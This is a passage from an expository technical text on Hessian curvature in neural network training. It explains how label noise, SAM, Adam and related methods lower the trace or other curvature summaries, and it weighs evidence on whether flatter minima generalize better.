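This is good evidence of weak curvature with mixed signs, but weaker evidence of a nearby saddle, because the gradient hadn't vanished. In the 2-bit run, the gradient's length was about 1.1% of the weight vector's. In a quadratic approximation, the gradient is H times the displacement from the critical point, so the displacement must be at least 0.011/1.64, or about 0.7% of the weight vector's length. If the gradient lay mostly along directions with a curvature of 0.01, the displacement would be longer than the weight vector, and the quadratic approximation would probably no longer apply.

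Mixed signs also don't distinguish low-precision training from ordinary training. Li and colleagues found them in the transformer layers of the original full-precision model too, and other trained networks usually have some negative eigenvalues (section 5). A flat valley with small positive eigenvalues could also slow training by much the same amount. Small changes to the precise weights usually leave the rounded copies unchanged, so the exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The usual workaround, which this paper also uses, is to copy the gradient from the rounded weights to the precise ones, and the measured curvature depends on that choice.

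The proposed remedy periodically moves the precise weights part of the way toward their rounded values and adds random noise during training. In tests with 1 to 2 bits per weight, training with it reached the same loss 1.5 to 4 times faster than with the best existing method. In the 2-bit model, moving the weights 40% of the way raised the largest absolute eigenvalue from 1.64 to 3.09. The speedup doesn't show that the remedy works by escaping saddles, because moving the weights also reduces the rounding error.

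These spectra have similar proportions of positive and negative eigenvalues, but that doesn't determine the sign of the trace, because the positive ones could be larger. The Hessian-vector products used to compute the spectra would also give both traces without extra computation. A participation ratio below 1 would confirm that upward and downward curvature nearly cancel, but showing that training is near a saddle would also require finding a nearby point where the gradient is zero.

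## How does training change the two traces?

Noise causes some training methods to steadily lower Tr(H), even though the loss they minimize has no term for curvature. Near a minimum, noise in the weights raises the average loss in proportion to Tr(H) (section 1), so training drifts toward minima where this increase is smaller. The type of noise and the learning rate determine whether the drift lowers Tr(H), λmax or some other function of the Hessian. Tr(H²) matters mainly at large learning rates, and it also limits which minima small-batch training can stay at.

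Curvature can rise or fall during training. Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that λmax tends to rise under full-batch gradient descent until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks*, saw both λmax and the trace fall during training in two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and DenseNet.

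### How noisy labels lower the trace

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from one example or a small batch. In the label-noise version, we add a fresh random error to each label before every step. For the two-weight network of section 1, let the noisy target be 1 + z, where z is δ or −δ with equal probability, and let e = ab − 1 be the error without noise. One step changes a to a − η(e − z)b and b to b − η(e − z)a. If we square both and subtract, the terms proportional to η cancel, and a² − b² becomes

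(a² − b²)(1 − η²(e − z)²).

Without noise, this factor approaches 1 as the error vanishes, and training stops at the first point it reaches on the curve ab = 1. With noise, (e − z)² averages at least δ², so a² − b² keeps shrinking while the loss keeps ab close to 1. The weights therefore drift along the curve toward (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where the trace reaches its minimum of 2. The table shows approximate values for η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, starting from the sharp minimum at (10, 0.1).

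| Steps | a | b | Tr(H) | Tr(H²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 10,002 |
| 74,000 | 3.18 | 0.31 | 10.2 | 104 |
| 164,000 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 255,000 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 2.00 | 4.0 |

The same thing happens in larger networks with squared error, for the following reasons:

1. Training first fits the data. If there are more weights than examples, the minima with zero error usually form a curve or surface along which the loss is flat.
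2. Noise z in the label of example i adds ηzgᵢ to the step, where gᵢ is the gradient of the output. The covariance of zgᵢ is δ² times the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, which is δ²H at a perfect fit. The noise therefore moves the weights only in curved directions, and most strongly in the steepest.
3. In a direction with curvature λ, each step adds η²δ²λ to the variance of the weights, and the pull of the loss removes a fraction of about 2ηλ. These balance at a variance of ηδ²/2. The curvature λ cancels, so the weights jitter equally in all curved directions.
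4. By the noise formula of section 1, this jitter raises the average loss by ηδ²Tr(H)/4. The loss itself doesn't change along the set of minima, so this extra term determines the drift there, and the weights move toward a smaller trace.

Each step moves the weights by about η²δ²/4 times the gradient of the trace along the set, so a noticeable change takes on the order of 1/η² steps. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* that a minimum with zero error attracts this kind of training only if it locally minimizes the average of |gᵢ|² among such minima. For half the squared error, that average is Tr(H). Their analysis covers only about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the weights move about η^0.4, a distance that shrinks to zero as η does.

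*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) followed the drift for the full 1/η² steps and proved that, as η goes to zero, the weights follow a path that continuously lowers the trace. (The paper's informal explanation has a factor of ½ where its theorem has ¼. The two-weight network confirms the ¼, because only that factor makes a² − b² shrink by η²δ² per step.) The proof requires a smooth loss and a smooth set of minima where the Hessian has the same number of nonzero eigenvalues everywhere. ReLU networks don't meet these conditions exactly.

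Blanc and colleagues saw both phases in a small ReLU network trained to fit a curve to 12 points. The training loss first fell to nearly zero. Much later, the curve became simpler, and its length settled at about 4.3, compared with 5.2 without label noise.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They started from two solutions that classified every training image correctly but had test accuracies of only 76% and 48%. Ordinary SGD would stay at such solutions because every example's gradient is zero at a perfect fit. After they began flipping labels at random with probability 0.2, the trace fell and test accuracy rose. Test accuracy reached the level of ordinary SGD from random weights when training began at the first solution, and came within 1% of that level when it began at the second.

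Ordinary mini-batch noise doesn't have such a simple effect. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever and so can't steadily lower any fixed function of the Hessian.

### Large learning rates and the squared trace

In step 3 above, the loss actually removes a fraction 2ηλ − η²λ² of the variance, not 2ηλ. The balance is therefore at ηδ²/(2 − ηλ), and the weights jitter more in steep directions than in shallow ones. Damian and colleagues show that label-noise SGD with batches of B examples then approximately minimizes the loss plus ηδ²/B times

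R = −(1/2η) Σᵢ ln(1 − ηλᵢ/2) = Tr(H)/4 + ηTr(H²)/16 + η²Tr(H³)/48 + …

The Tr(H²) term is thus the first correction for a learning rate that isn't tiny. For ten outlier eigenvalues of 100 and η = 0.01, the Tr(H) term is 250, the Tr(H²) term is 62.5, and the full sum is about 347. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the Tr(H²) term would be 6.25.

As η approaches 2/λmax, the largest eigenvalue makes R grow without limit, and R becomes roughly proportional to λmax. The growth is only logarithmic, so this happens slowly. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, strengthens the effect. At the common setting of 0.9, it multiplies the weight on R by ten.

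### Which methods lower which summaries?

The trace matters in label-noise training because the noise covariance is proportional to H. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the weights fluctuate most where the curvature is weakest. Li and colleagues prove that the weights then move randomly along the minima, with a drift that lowers the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues. Halving an eigenvalue of 0.1 reduces that sum as much as halving one of 100.

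Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method intended to find flat minima. It takes a short step of length ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

θ → θ − η∇L(θ + ρ∇L/|∇L|).

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) was designed to minimize the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. At a minimum of the loss, this highest value exceeds the loss by about ½ρ²λmax, where λmax is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) proves that SAM lowers λmax when each step uses the full training set, but lowers the Hessian's trace when each step uses one example.

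A Taylor expansion helps explain the difference. If u is the unit vector pointing uphill, the shifted gradient includes the gradient of ½ρ²uᵀHu with u held fixed. In full-batch training, u gradually lines up with the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue, so uᵀHu approaches λmax. With squared error and a single example i, the Hessian near a perfect fit is approximately gᵢgᵢᵀ. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is |gᵢ|², and the example's loss gradient already points along gᵢ or −gᵢ. Averaging |gᵢ|² over the examples gives Tr(H).

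Wen and colleagues note that the alignment may not hold for batch sizes in between, which most people use. Their theorems also assume that ρ and η are small. They found that exactly minimizing the loss at the uphill point would favor minima where the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is low. SAM avoids this because its update leaves out how the uphill direction changes with the weights.

Training with random weight perturbations lowers the trace more directly. Gradient-free training draws a random Gaussian vector v, measures the loss at θ + sv and θ − sv, and moves the weights along v in proportion to the difference. On average, these steps follow the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the mean of L under Gaussian weight noise of size s. This smoothed loss is approximately L + s²Tr(H)/2. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) proves that such training approaches the minima with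 the smallest trace if the loss is convex and smooth enough. The effect can be very weak because the trace has a weight of only 0.0000005 when s = 0.001.

Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, compute an ordinary gradient at randomly perturbed weights and add further noise to each step so that training can explore other minima. This takes one gradient per step, whereas SAM takes two. In the long run, the probability of finding the weights at θ is intended to be proportional to

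exp(−β(L + s²Tr(H)/2)),

where a larger β means less of the exploratory noise. They set s to β^(−0.275). As β grows, the weight on the trace, βs²/2, then increases, while the factor βs⁴ in front of the next terms of the Taylor expansion decreases as β^(−0.1).

That decrease is extremely slow, and the bound on the leftover terms also grows as the square of the number of weights. With a million weights and a constant of 1, the bound times β would fall below 1 only for β above 10¹²⁰. The theory therefore gives little assurance for large networks, even if the method works well on them.

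At a perfect fit with label noise, the average squared gradient of weight i is proportional to Hᵢᵢ, so Adam (section 5) divides that weight's steps by a multiple of √Hᵢᵢ. The variance of the weight's jitter is then proportional to 1/√Hᵢᵢ, and the drift lowers the sum of √Hᵢᵢ over all weights instead of the trace, which is the sum of Hᵢᵢ. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) proves this for small learning rates.

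For the two-weight network, the sum is |a| + |b|, which is also smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on the curve of minima. Lowering the trace and following Adam's drift have different effects in a linear model that writes each coefficient as wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ² and trains the u's and v's. With inputs of equal size, lowering the trace minimizes the sum of |wⱼ|, while Adam's drift minimizes the sum of √|wⱼ|. The absolute values sum to 1 for both (1, 0) and (½, ½), but their square roots sum to 1 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second. Adam therefore tends more strongly to set coefficients to zero.

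Reducing the trace helps training find models with few nonzero coefficients. Li and colleagues prove that if only k of the d true coefficients are nonzero, label-noise SGD can recover them from a number of examples proportional to k ln d. Gradient descent from large initial weights needs a number of examples proportional to d.

The choice of summary can matter. Suppose, for example, that minimum A has nonzero eigenvalues 3 and 3, and minimum B has 5 and 0.5.

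| Training method | Quantity it lowers | Value at A | Value at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise with a tiny learning rate, one-example SAM, or random perturbations | Tr(H) | 6 | 5.5 |
| Label noise with a learning rate of 0.2 | R | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Equal noise in all directions | Sum of ln λᵢ | 2.20 | 0.92 |
| Full-batch SAM | λmax | 3 | 5 |

Tr(H²) is 18 at A and 25.25 at B. It matters more at higher learning rates, so label noise favors B at a tiny learning rate but A at 0.2. The table omits Adam because its drift depends on how the eigenvectors align with individual weights.

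### Which minima can SGD stay at?

The learning rate also rules out some minima. As section 5 showed, full-batch gradient descent can stay near a minimum only if λmax is at most 2/η. *The Alignment Property of SGD Noise and How It Helps Select Flat Minima* (Wu, Wang and Su, 2022) showed that for SGD on squared error, the Frobenius norm, √Tr(H²), must also stay within a limit.

Suppose that the weights are a small displacement Δ away from a perfect fit, so the loss is L = ½ΔᵀHΔ. A batch of B examples gives the full gradient plus sampling noise, whose covariance we can write as Σ/B. The average loss after one step is the loss after a full-batch step plus

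η²Tr(HΣ)/(2B).

Each example's gradient is its error times gᵢ. If the sizes of the errors are unrelated to the gᵢ, then Σ is approximately the average squared error, 2L, times the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, which is H. (This leaves out the square of the mean gradient, which is usually much smaller.) The added loss is then about L·η²Tr(H²)/B. The loss after the full-batch step can't be negative, so the average loss grows by a factor of at least η²Tr(H²)/B. If this factor is above 1, the loss grows exponentially and SGD leaves the minimum. To stay there, it needs

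√Tr(H²) ≤ √B/η.

Wu and colleagues replace the assumption about the errors with a constant that measures how well the noise aligns with the curvature. This changes the limit only by a constant factor. They prove this alignment for linear networks and random-feature models, and confirm it experimentally in nonlinear networks.

For η = 0.1 and B = 64, the Frobenius norm can be at most 80 and λmax at most 20. Sixteen eigenvalues of 20 would meet both limits exactly. More generally, if k outliers all equal 2/η, the minimum violates the Frobenius limit only when k is greater than B/4. For the 1/i spectrum of section 5, Tr(H²) is 1.645 times λmax², so the Frobenius limit is stricter than the full-batch limit only for batches of six or fewer.

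Even then, the trace may give a stricter limit. Suppose a thousand training examples have perpendicular gradients, each of squared length c, and SGD uses one example at a time. The Frobenius limit allows learning rates up to about 32/c, but SGD is unstable above 2/Tr(H) (section 5), which equals 2/c here. The Frobenius limit is too loose because its derivation leaves out the loss that remains after the full-batch step.

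These limits only rule out some minima, so unlike label noise, they don't make training drift toward flatter minima among those they allow.

### Adding the trace to the loss

The training loss can also penalize the trace explicitly. Sankar and colleagues add to the loss a multiple of the sum of the layers' Hessian traces, which equals Tr(H) for the whole network. They estimate each trace with Hutchinson's method. The gradient of this penalty involves third derivatives of the loss, so they apply the penalty only at intervals to reduce computation.

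The penalty helped the VGG11 image classifier most, reducing its test error on CIFAR-10 from 18.2% to 15.1%. ResNet-18's error on the same images barely changed, going from 11.97% to 11.95%. The other five combinations of network and data improved by 0.06 to 0.27 percentage points. Penalizing only the middle layers worked about as well as penalizing every layer.

Once a classifier labels its training examples correctly, it can reduce such a penalty just by becoming more confident, because this lowers the trace (section 3).

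Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Generalization of Deep Neural Networks by Optimum Shifting*, reduce the trace without a penalty term. They take a small batch, hold the final layer's inputs and outputs fixed, and solve for the smallest weights V that map those inputs to those outputs. If the layer has 1,024 inputs and the batch has 300 examples, many choices of V give the same outputs. The loss on this batch stays the same, and the loss on the remaining data should change little if the features of each class have nearly collapsed to a single point.

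They prove that the trace lies between C₀ + C₁|V|² and C₀ + C₂|V|², where the three constants don't depend on V. Shrinking V lowers both limits but doesn't guarantee a lower trace, because the trace could move from near the lower limit to near the upper one. In the trained networks they examined, both the trace and λmax did fall. Applying the method to an already trained ResNet-50 raised its accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 76.6%, but most of the other gains were smaller.

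### Penalizing the bound that uses both traces

Omae and colleagues penalize the Wolkowicz–Styan upper bound on λmax, μ + σ√(D−1), which depends on both traces. Differentiating the bound with respect to a single eigenvalue λᵢ shows how this differs from penalizing the trace:

1/D + √(D−1)(λᵢ − μ)/(Dσ).

A trace penalty lowers every eigenvalue with equal strength, including the negative ones, so it can make a saddle steeper. Under the bound penalty, the strength depends on the eigenvalue. It is greatest for λmax and changes sign at μ − σ/√(D−1). Section 2 showed that λmin is never above this value, so the penalty always tends to raise the smallest eigenvalue or leave it alone. With a single outlier and all other eigenvalues equal, only the outlier is affected. (In a network, the eigenvalues can't change independently, so these are only tendencies.)

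In 100 randomly initialized networks, σ contributed more to the bound's gradient than μ did. The squared trace enters the bound only through σ, so it had most of the influence.

To test the penalty, Omae and colleagues used the same type of 13-parameter classifier and 50-point data set as in their earlier study. They ran plain gradient descent from 3,000 random starting points. 2,799 runs met their convergence criterion, and removing near-duplicates left 1,124 critical points. They called the 113 with the highest bounds sharp and the 113 with the lowest bounds flat.

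They then trained again from the same 226 starting points with each of three methods: the bound penalty, a penalty on the trace alone that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023, and adaptive SAM, a version of SAM that takes weight sizes into account. Each method ran for 5,000 steps, followed by up to 5,000 steps of plain gradient descent.

| Result | Trace penalty | Adaptive SAM | Bound penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
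| λmax from the 113 sharp starts | Lower than plain training | Much lower | Much lower |
| Test score from the sharp starts | Better than plain training | Better still | Better still |
| λmax from the 113 flat starts | Low, as with plain training | Low, as with plain training | Low, as with plain training |

The smallest eigenvalue was close to zero in most cases, but from the flat starts, adaptive SAM sometimes ended with a clearly negative one. Omae and colleagues plotted the loss around one of these points and found an obvious saddle. They made a similar plot for the bound penalty, at a point where the smallest eigenvalue was among the lowest for that method, and found no clear saddle. This fits a penalty that tends to raise λmin, but one plotted point per method is weak evidence. The test score was again macro F1. The bound penalty also produced simpler boundaries between the two classes.

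The improvement over plain training is probably exaggerated. Omae and colleagues chose the sharp starts because plain gradient descent from them had ended at unusually sharp points. Almost any change to the training would lead to different endpoints, which would probably be less sharp on average. Running plain gradient descent from the same starts, with a small random disturbance added, would show how much of the improvement comes from this selection.

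The selection has less effect on the comparison between the three methods, but that comparison depends on how strongly each method was applied. Both penalties had a coefficient of 0.01, but their effects may not have been equally strong. A larger coefficient might have closed the gap between the trace penalty and the bound penalty.

Like the trace formulas in section 2, the exact gradient of the bound applies only to networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Computing it also takes time proportional to the square of the number of examples, because the trace of the Hessian's square has a term for every pair of examples. Examples that the network already classifies correctly with near certainty contribute almost nothing, so leaving them out could save some time.

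For deeper networks, the Hessian-vector products of section 4 could estimate both traces, and automatic differentiation could then approximate the gradient of the bound. With small batches, however, the usual estimate of Tr(H²) is biased, so the penalty would act partly on differences between batches.

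## Does a smaller trace mean better performance on new data?

Networks with a smaller trace often perform better on new data, but the connection is unreliable. Researchers have proved the connection for some simple models and found counterexamples in others that differ only slightly. In trained networks, the measured correlation ranges from strong to absent, and part of it may come from the training method, the size of the weights or the network's confidence rather than from curvature.

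A network generalizes if it performs well on data it did not see in training. Many studies measure the generalization gap, the loss on new data minus the training loss. A small gap doesn't guarantee good performance, since a network that guesses at random has a gap near zero.

### The case for flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, used description length to argue that flat minima generalize better. In a flat region, we can round the weights coarsely without raising the loss much, so we need fewer bits to describe the network. A network with a short description has less room to store accidental details of the training data. In experiments supporting the link between flatness and generalization, Keskar and colleagues (2017) found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse generalization than training with small ones.

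But the total saving in the description-length argument depends on the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, not on the trace. The rounding formula in section 5 shows that reducing the curvature in a direction to a quarter of its value saves one bit, however large the curvature was.

PAC-Bayes bounds lead to the trace more directly. They limit the average loss on new data when we draw the weights at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the training data. The limit grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which measures how far Q is from a distribution P that we fixed in advance. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (2022) uses a version for losses between 0 and C. With its free constant set to ½ and n training examples, the bound is

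average loss on new data ≤ 2 × average training loss + 2C(KL + ln(1/δ))/n,

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Let Q be a Gaussian cloud around the trained weights with variance s² in every direction, and let P be the same cloud around the starting weights. If training moved the weights by a distance v, then KL = v²/(2s²). By the noise formula of section 1, the average training loss over Q is about L(θ) + s²Tr(H)/2. The right-hand side becomes

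2L(θ) + s²Tr(H) + Cv²/(s²n) + 2C ln(1/δ)/n.

A wide cloud makes the trace term large, and a narrow one makes the distance term large. The best compromise is s² = v√(C/(n·Tr(H))), for which the two terms add up to

2v√(C·Tr(H)/n).

Strictly, we have to choose s before seeing the data, but trying a grid of values loosens the bound only slightly. The distance multiplies the square root of the trace, so halving the distance lowers this term as much as cutting the trace to a quarter of its value. The term can therefore be large even when the trace is small, if the weights moved far to get there.

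The ten-outlier example of section 1 has a trace of 1,000. If n is 50,000 and C is 1, the term is 0.28 when the weights moved a distance of 1 and 2.8 when they moved a distance of 10. A value of 2.8 is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1.

*Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and Ju, 2023) proves a bound with the same dependence on distance, trace and number of examples. It applies to the trained weights rather than to an average over a cloud of weights around them, but it requires the largest trace over all the weights that training might reach and over the whole data distribution, including unseen examples. Measuring the trace at one trained network on its training data is therefore not enough to evaluate such a bound. Because these are upper bounds, a large value doesn't show that a network generalizes badly.

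### One function, many traces

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) raised the main objection. If we multiply one layer's weights and biases in a ReLU network by c > 0 and divide the next layer's weights by c, every output stays the same but the Hessian changes. In the two-weight network of section 1, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) perform equally well on any data, although their traces are 2 and 100.01. A large trace therefore can't by itself cause poor generalization.

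The PAC-Bayes term above has the same weakness. If the starting weights are zero, v√Tr(H) is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). But *Robust Fine-Tuning* gives each layer its own noise level. Optimizing each level separately turns the term into 2√(C/n) times the sum of vᵢ√Tr(Hᵢ) over the layers, where vᵢ is the distance that layer i moved and Hᵢ is its block of the Hessian. For the two-weight network, this sum is |a||b| + |b||a|, which is 2 at every minimum. Weighting each layer's curvature by the size of its weights removes the effect of the rescaling, at least when we measure distances from zero.

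Petzka and colleagues (2021) used a similar idea to define relative flatness. For the last layer of a classifier, let wᵢ be the weights that produce the score of class i, and let Hᵢⱼ be the block of the Hessian that links wᵢ to wⱼ. Relative flatness is the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)Tr(Hᵢⱼ) over all pairs of classes, and a lower value means a flatter minimum. For the two-weight network, it is b²a², which is 1 at every minimum. Relative flatness still falls when a classifier becomes more confident, which is one reason Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, considers it potentially misleading.

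Another reply is to compare only networks trained in the same way, because ordinary training doesn't pick a rescaling at random. In the two-weight network, for example, weights that start balanced stay balanced, because small gradient steps barely change a² − b² (section 7). The trace could then help predict generalization, even though rescaling the weights by hand would change it. But the comparison has to hold almost everything else fixed, because changing the learning rate or batch size can affect both the trace and test performance.

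### Where the flattest solutions generalize

Minimizing the trace can help in deep matrix factorization, where a model multiplies several weight matrices together to reconstruct an unknown matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. In *What Is the Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization?*, Gatmiry and colleagues (2023) proved that, among solutions that fit the measurements exactly, minimizing the trace is approximately the same as minimizing the sum of the product's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in perpendicular directions. Minimizing this sum favors low-rank matrices, so it can recover a low-rank matrix from far fewer measurements than the matrix has entries.

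The two-weight network shows where the sum comes from. If the target is m instead of 1, the minima satisfy ab = m and the trace is a² + b². Its smallest value is 2|m|, reached when |a| = |b|, so the trace of the flattest solution depends only on the size of the product. The result for full matrices requires that the true matrix have low rank and that the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices.

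In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed that small changes in architecture can affect whether the flattest solutions generalize. Each input in their task is a list of d signs, +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. For two-layer ReLU networks without biases, they proved that the flattest solutions generalize. With biases, some of the flattest solutions only memorize the training examples, and methods that minimize sharpness can fail to generalize. With a simplified form of layer normalization, some of the flattest solutions still memorize, but the sharpness-minimizing methods generalize, so flatness alone can't explain their success.

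Harwani uses the same task to build a memorizing network and a generalizing network with equal traces. The memorizing network has one hidden unit for each training example, and each unit's bias keeps it inactive on every other input. The generalizing network has four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two signs. Both networks fit the training data exactly, so each trace is the average squared length of the output's gradient (section 3).

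Neither network could have a smaller trace and still fit the training data exactly. For a given input, an active hidden unit with output h and output weight a contributes h² + a²(d + 1) to the squared gradient. This is at least 2|ah|√(d + 1), and the products ah must add up to the label, 1 or −1, so no exact fit can have a trace below 2√(d + 1). Suppose each input has 15 signs (d = 15), the training set contains 1,000 of the 32,768 possible inputs, and the active unit always outputs 2. Both networks then reach the minimum of 8. The other values in the table follow from Harwani's construction and the formulas in section 3.

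| Quantity | Memorizing network | Generalizing network |
|---|---|---|
| Tr(H) | 8 | 8 |
| Tr(H²) | 0.064 | about 5.9 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.008 | about 1.2 |
| Squared length of the weight vector | 844,250 | 49 |
| Output on inputs outside the training set | Always 0 | Always correct |

The generalizing network is much sharper by both λmax and Tr(H²). Its examples that share a hidden unit have similar gradients, which concentrates the curvature in a few directions. In the memorizing network, all the gradients are perpendicular to each other, so the same total curvature spreads evenly over a thousand directions. Only the size of the weights clearly favors the generalizing network, and it multiplies the trace in the PAC-Bayes bound.

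Harwani also trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 or 113. On this task, networks often memorize the training examples long before they generalize, a delay known as grokking. With sharpness-aware minimization (SAM, section 7) alone, the networks reached much flatter solutions but still only memorized. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, did lead to generalization, and adding SAM to it achieved this in up to 75% fewer passes through the data. Each SAM step computes two gradients, so the combination saves at most about half the computation. These experiments measured λmax and relative flatness, not the trace.

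The result contradicts the claim by Han and colleagues (2025) that flatness may be necessary for grokking to end in generalization. They found that pushing networks away from flat solutions delayed generalization, but Harwani also observed sharp networks that generalized.

To explain the faster generalization with SAM, Harwani shows that at some weight scales SAM would leave the memorizing solution while gradient descent would stay there. But the generalizing solution has a larger λmax at the same scale, so by the same stability test SAM would leave it even more readily. The explanation works only if training reaches the generalizing solution at a different scale, or if something other than local stability matters.

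### Counting directions instead of adding curvatures

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that flatness matters but that the trace is the wrong way to measure it. Suppose that training adds the weight-decay penalty ½γ|θ|² to the loss. Their measure is the "soft rank" of the Hessian without the penalty,

Tr(H(H + γI)⁻¹) = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ).

Each direction adds almost 1 to the soft rank if its curvature is far above γ, one half if it equals γ, and almost 0 if it is far below. With ten outliers of 100 and a γ of 0.01, the soft rank is almost exactly 10. Quadrupling every outlier would quadruple the trace but leave the soft rank almost unchanged.

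The reason for counting directions comes from classical statistics. With a finite sample, the average gradient differs from its true value by random noise, which shifts the trained weights. In a well-specified model without weight decay, the variance of this noise along an eigenvector is λᵢ/n. Steeper directions have more noise, but the same amount of noise shifts the weights less in those directions. The two effects cancel, so each direction adds 1/n to the expected gap, however steep it is. Weight decay also reduces the shift, so directions with curvature well below γ add almost nothing, and the expected gap is about the soft rank divided by n.

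Shoham and colleagues prove this in the limit of many training examples for calibrated networks, whose predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. They also assume that the errors and the confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of the network's output. For other networks, they multiply the soft rank by the average squared error divided by the average uncertainty of the predictions. We can't estimate this factor from the training data of an overfitted classifier, because it approaches zero on the training examples, where the predictions are confident and correct, but can become very large on new data if the classifier makes confident mistakes.

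They also use the theory to argue against the plain trace. For a calibrated model without weight decay, the expected squared error in estimating the true parameters is Tr(H⁻¹)/n, so larger curvatures reduce the error. Whether sharpness is good or bad therefore depends on what we want to estimate.

The soft rank also largely avoids the rescaling objection. For the two-weight network with γ = 0.01, it is 0.995 at (1, 1) and 0.9999 at (10, 0.1). As γ goes to zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank, which rescaling can't change. Weight decay also removes the freedom to rescale, since (10, 0.1) is no longer a minimum when balanced weights compute the same function with a smaller penalty.

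Shoham and colleagues trained three small architectures on images of digits, house numbers and everyday objects, reduced to 7 by 7 gray pixels. They varied the amount of data, weight decay, batch size and learning rate. They computed each measure from the Fisher matrix F on the training data and calculated its Kendall rank correlation with the gap. If there are no ties, a correlation of τ means that the measure and the gap rank a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of networks in the same order.

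| Measure | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 | 92% |
| ½ ln det(F/γ + I) | 0.82 | 91% |
| Soft rank with a cheaper layer-by-layer approximation of F | 0.78 | 89% |
| Trace | 0.28 | 64% |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | 54% |

The logarithmic measure in the table is close to what the description-length argument suggests, and it did almost as well as the soft rank. However, both formulas contain the weight decay γ, which ranged over seven orders of magnitude in these experiments and directly affects how much a network overfits. The formulas for the trace and the largest eigenvalue don't contain γ. The comparison also didn't test γ alone as a predictor, so some of the advantage may come from including the weight decay and not from a better summary of the curvature. The smallest network had only about 4,000 weights, and it is unclear whether the results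 carry over to large ones.

### Measurements in trained networks

By 2023, the experimental evidence that flatter networks generalize better had weakened. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested sharpness measures that correct for weight size on image classifiers and language models, many of them transformers. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. It correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalization in some experiments and hurt it in others. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data from a different distribution than the training data.

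In *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020), Granziol gave a specific reason to doubt that a smaller trace means better performance on new data. Under cross-entropy, weight decay keeps the weights small, so the network is less confident and its trace can be larger (section 3). Granziol found that networks trained with weight decay could have better test accuracy and greater measured sharpness than networks trained without it. By contrast, in the two-weight network with squared error, confidence plays no role and weight decay lowers the trace.

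An informative study should therefore compare networks with the same loss, confidence and weight size. The table shows how far several studies did this.

| Networks compared | Same loss? | Same confidence? | Same weight size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models at equal pre-training loss | Yes | Yes, if the loss is the lowest possible | No |
| Checkpoints of a chemical language model | No | No | No |
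| Convolutional image classifiers | No | No | No, but the measure includes weight size |
| Fine-tuned language models | In some comparisons | No | No |

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) reported the strongest positive result in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They pre-trained language models to predict text, then measured how well the models learned another, "downstream" task. They compared models that had the same pre-training loss but differed in training time, size or training algorithm. Among these models, a smaller trace correlated strongly with better downstream performance. The researchers also proved a version of this result for an artificial pre-training and downstream task.

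Holding the loss fixed works especially well if the models reach the lowest possible loss. Cross-entropy is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so all such models make the same predictions with the same confidence. Differences in the trace must then come from the gradients inside the network. At a higher loss, two models can have the same average loss but very different confidence. Changing the model's size also changes the number and size of the weights, so the trace may predict better performance without causing it.

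In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) found no reliable relationship between the trace and downstream performance for models that take molecules as strings of symbols. They saved 16 checkpoints during pre-training, estimated the trace at each with Hutchinson's method, and tested the checkpoints on 36 tasks such as predicting toxicity. The trace fell almost steadily along with the pre-training loss. Performance after fine-tuning leveled off early, and its correlation with the trace ranged from negative to positive depending on the task. When they froze the model and trained only a linear predictor on its features, performance tended to get worse late in pre-training, while the trace kept falling.

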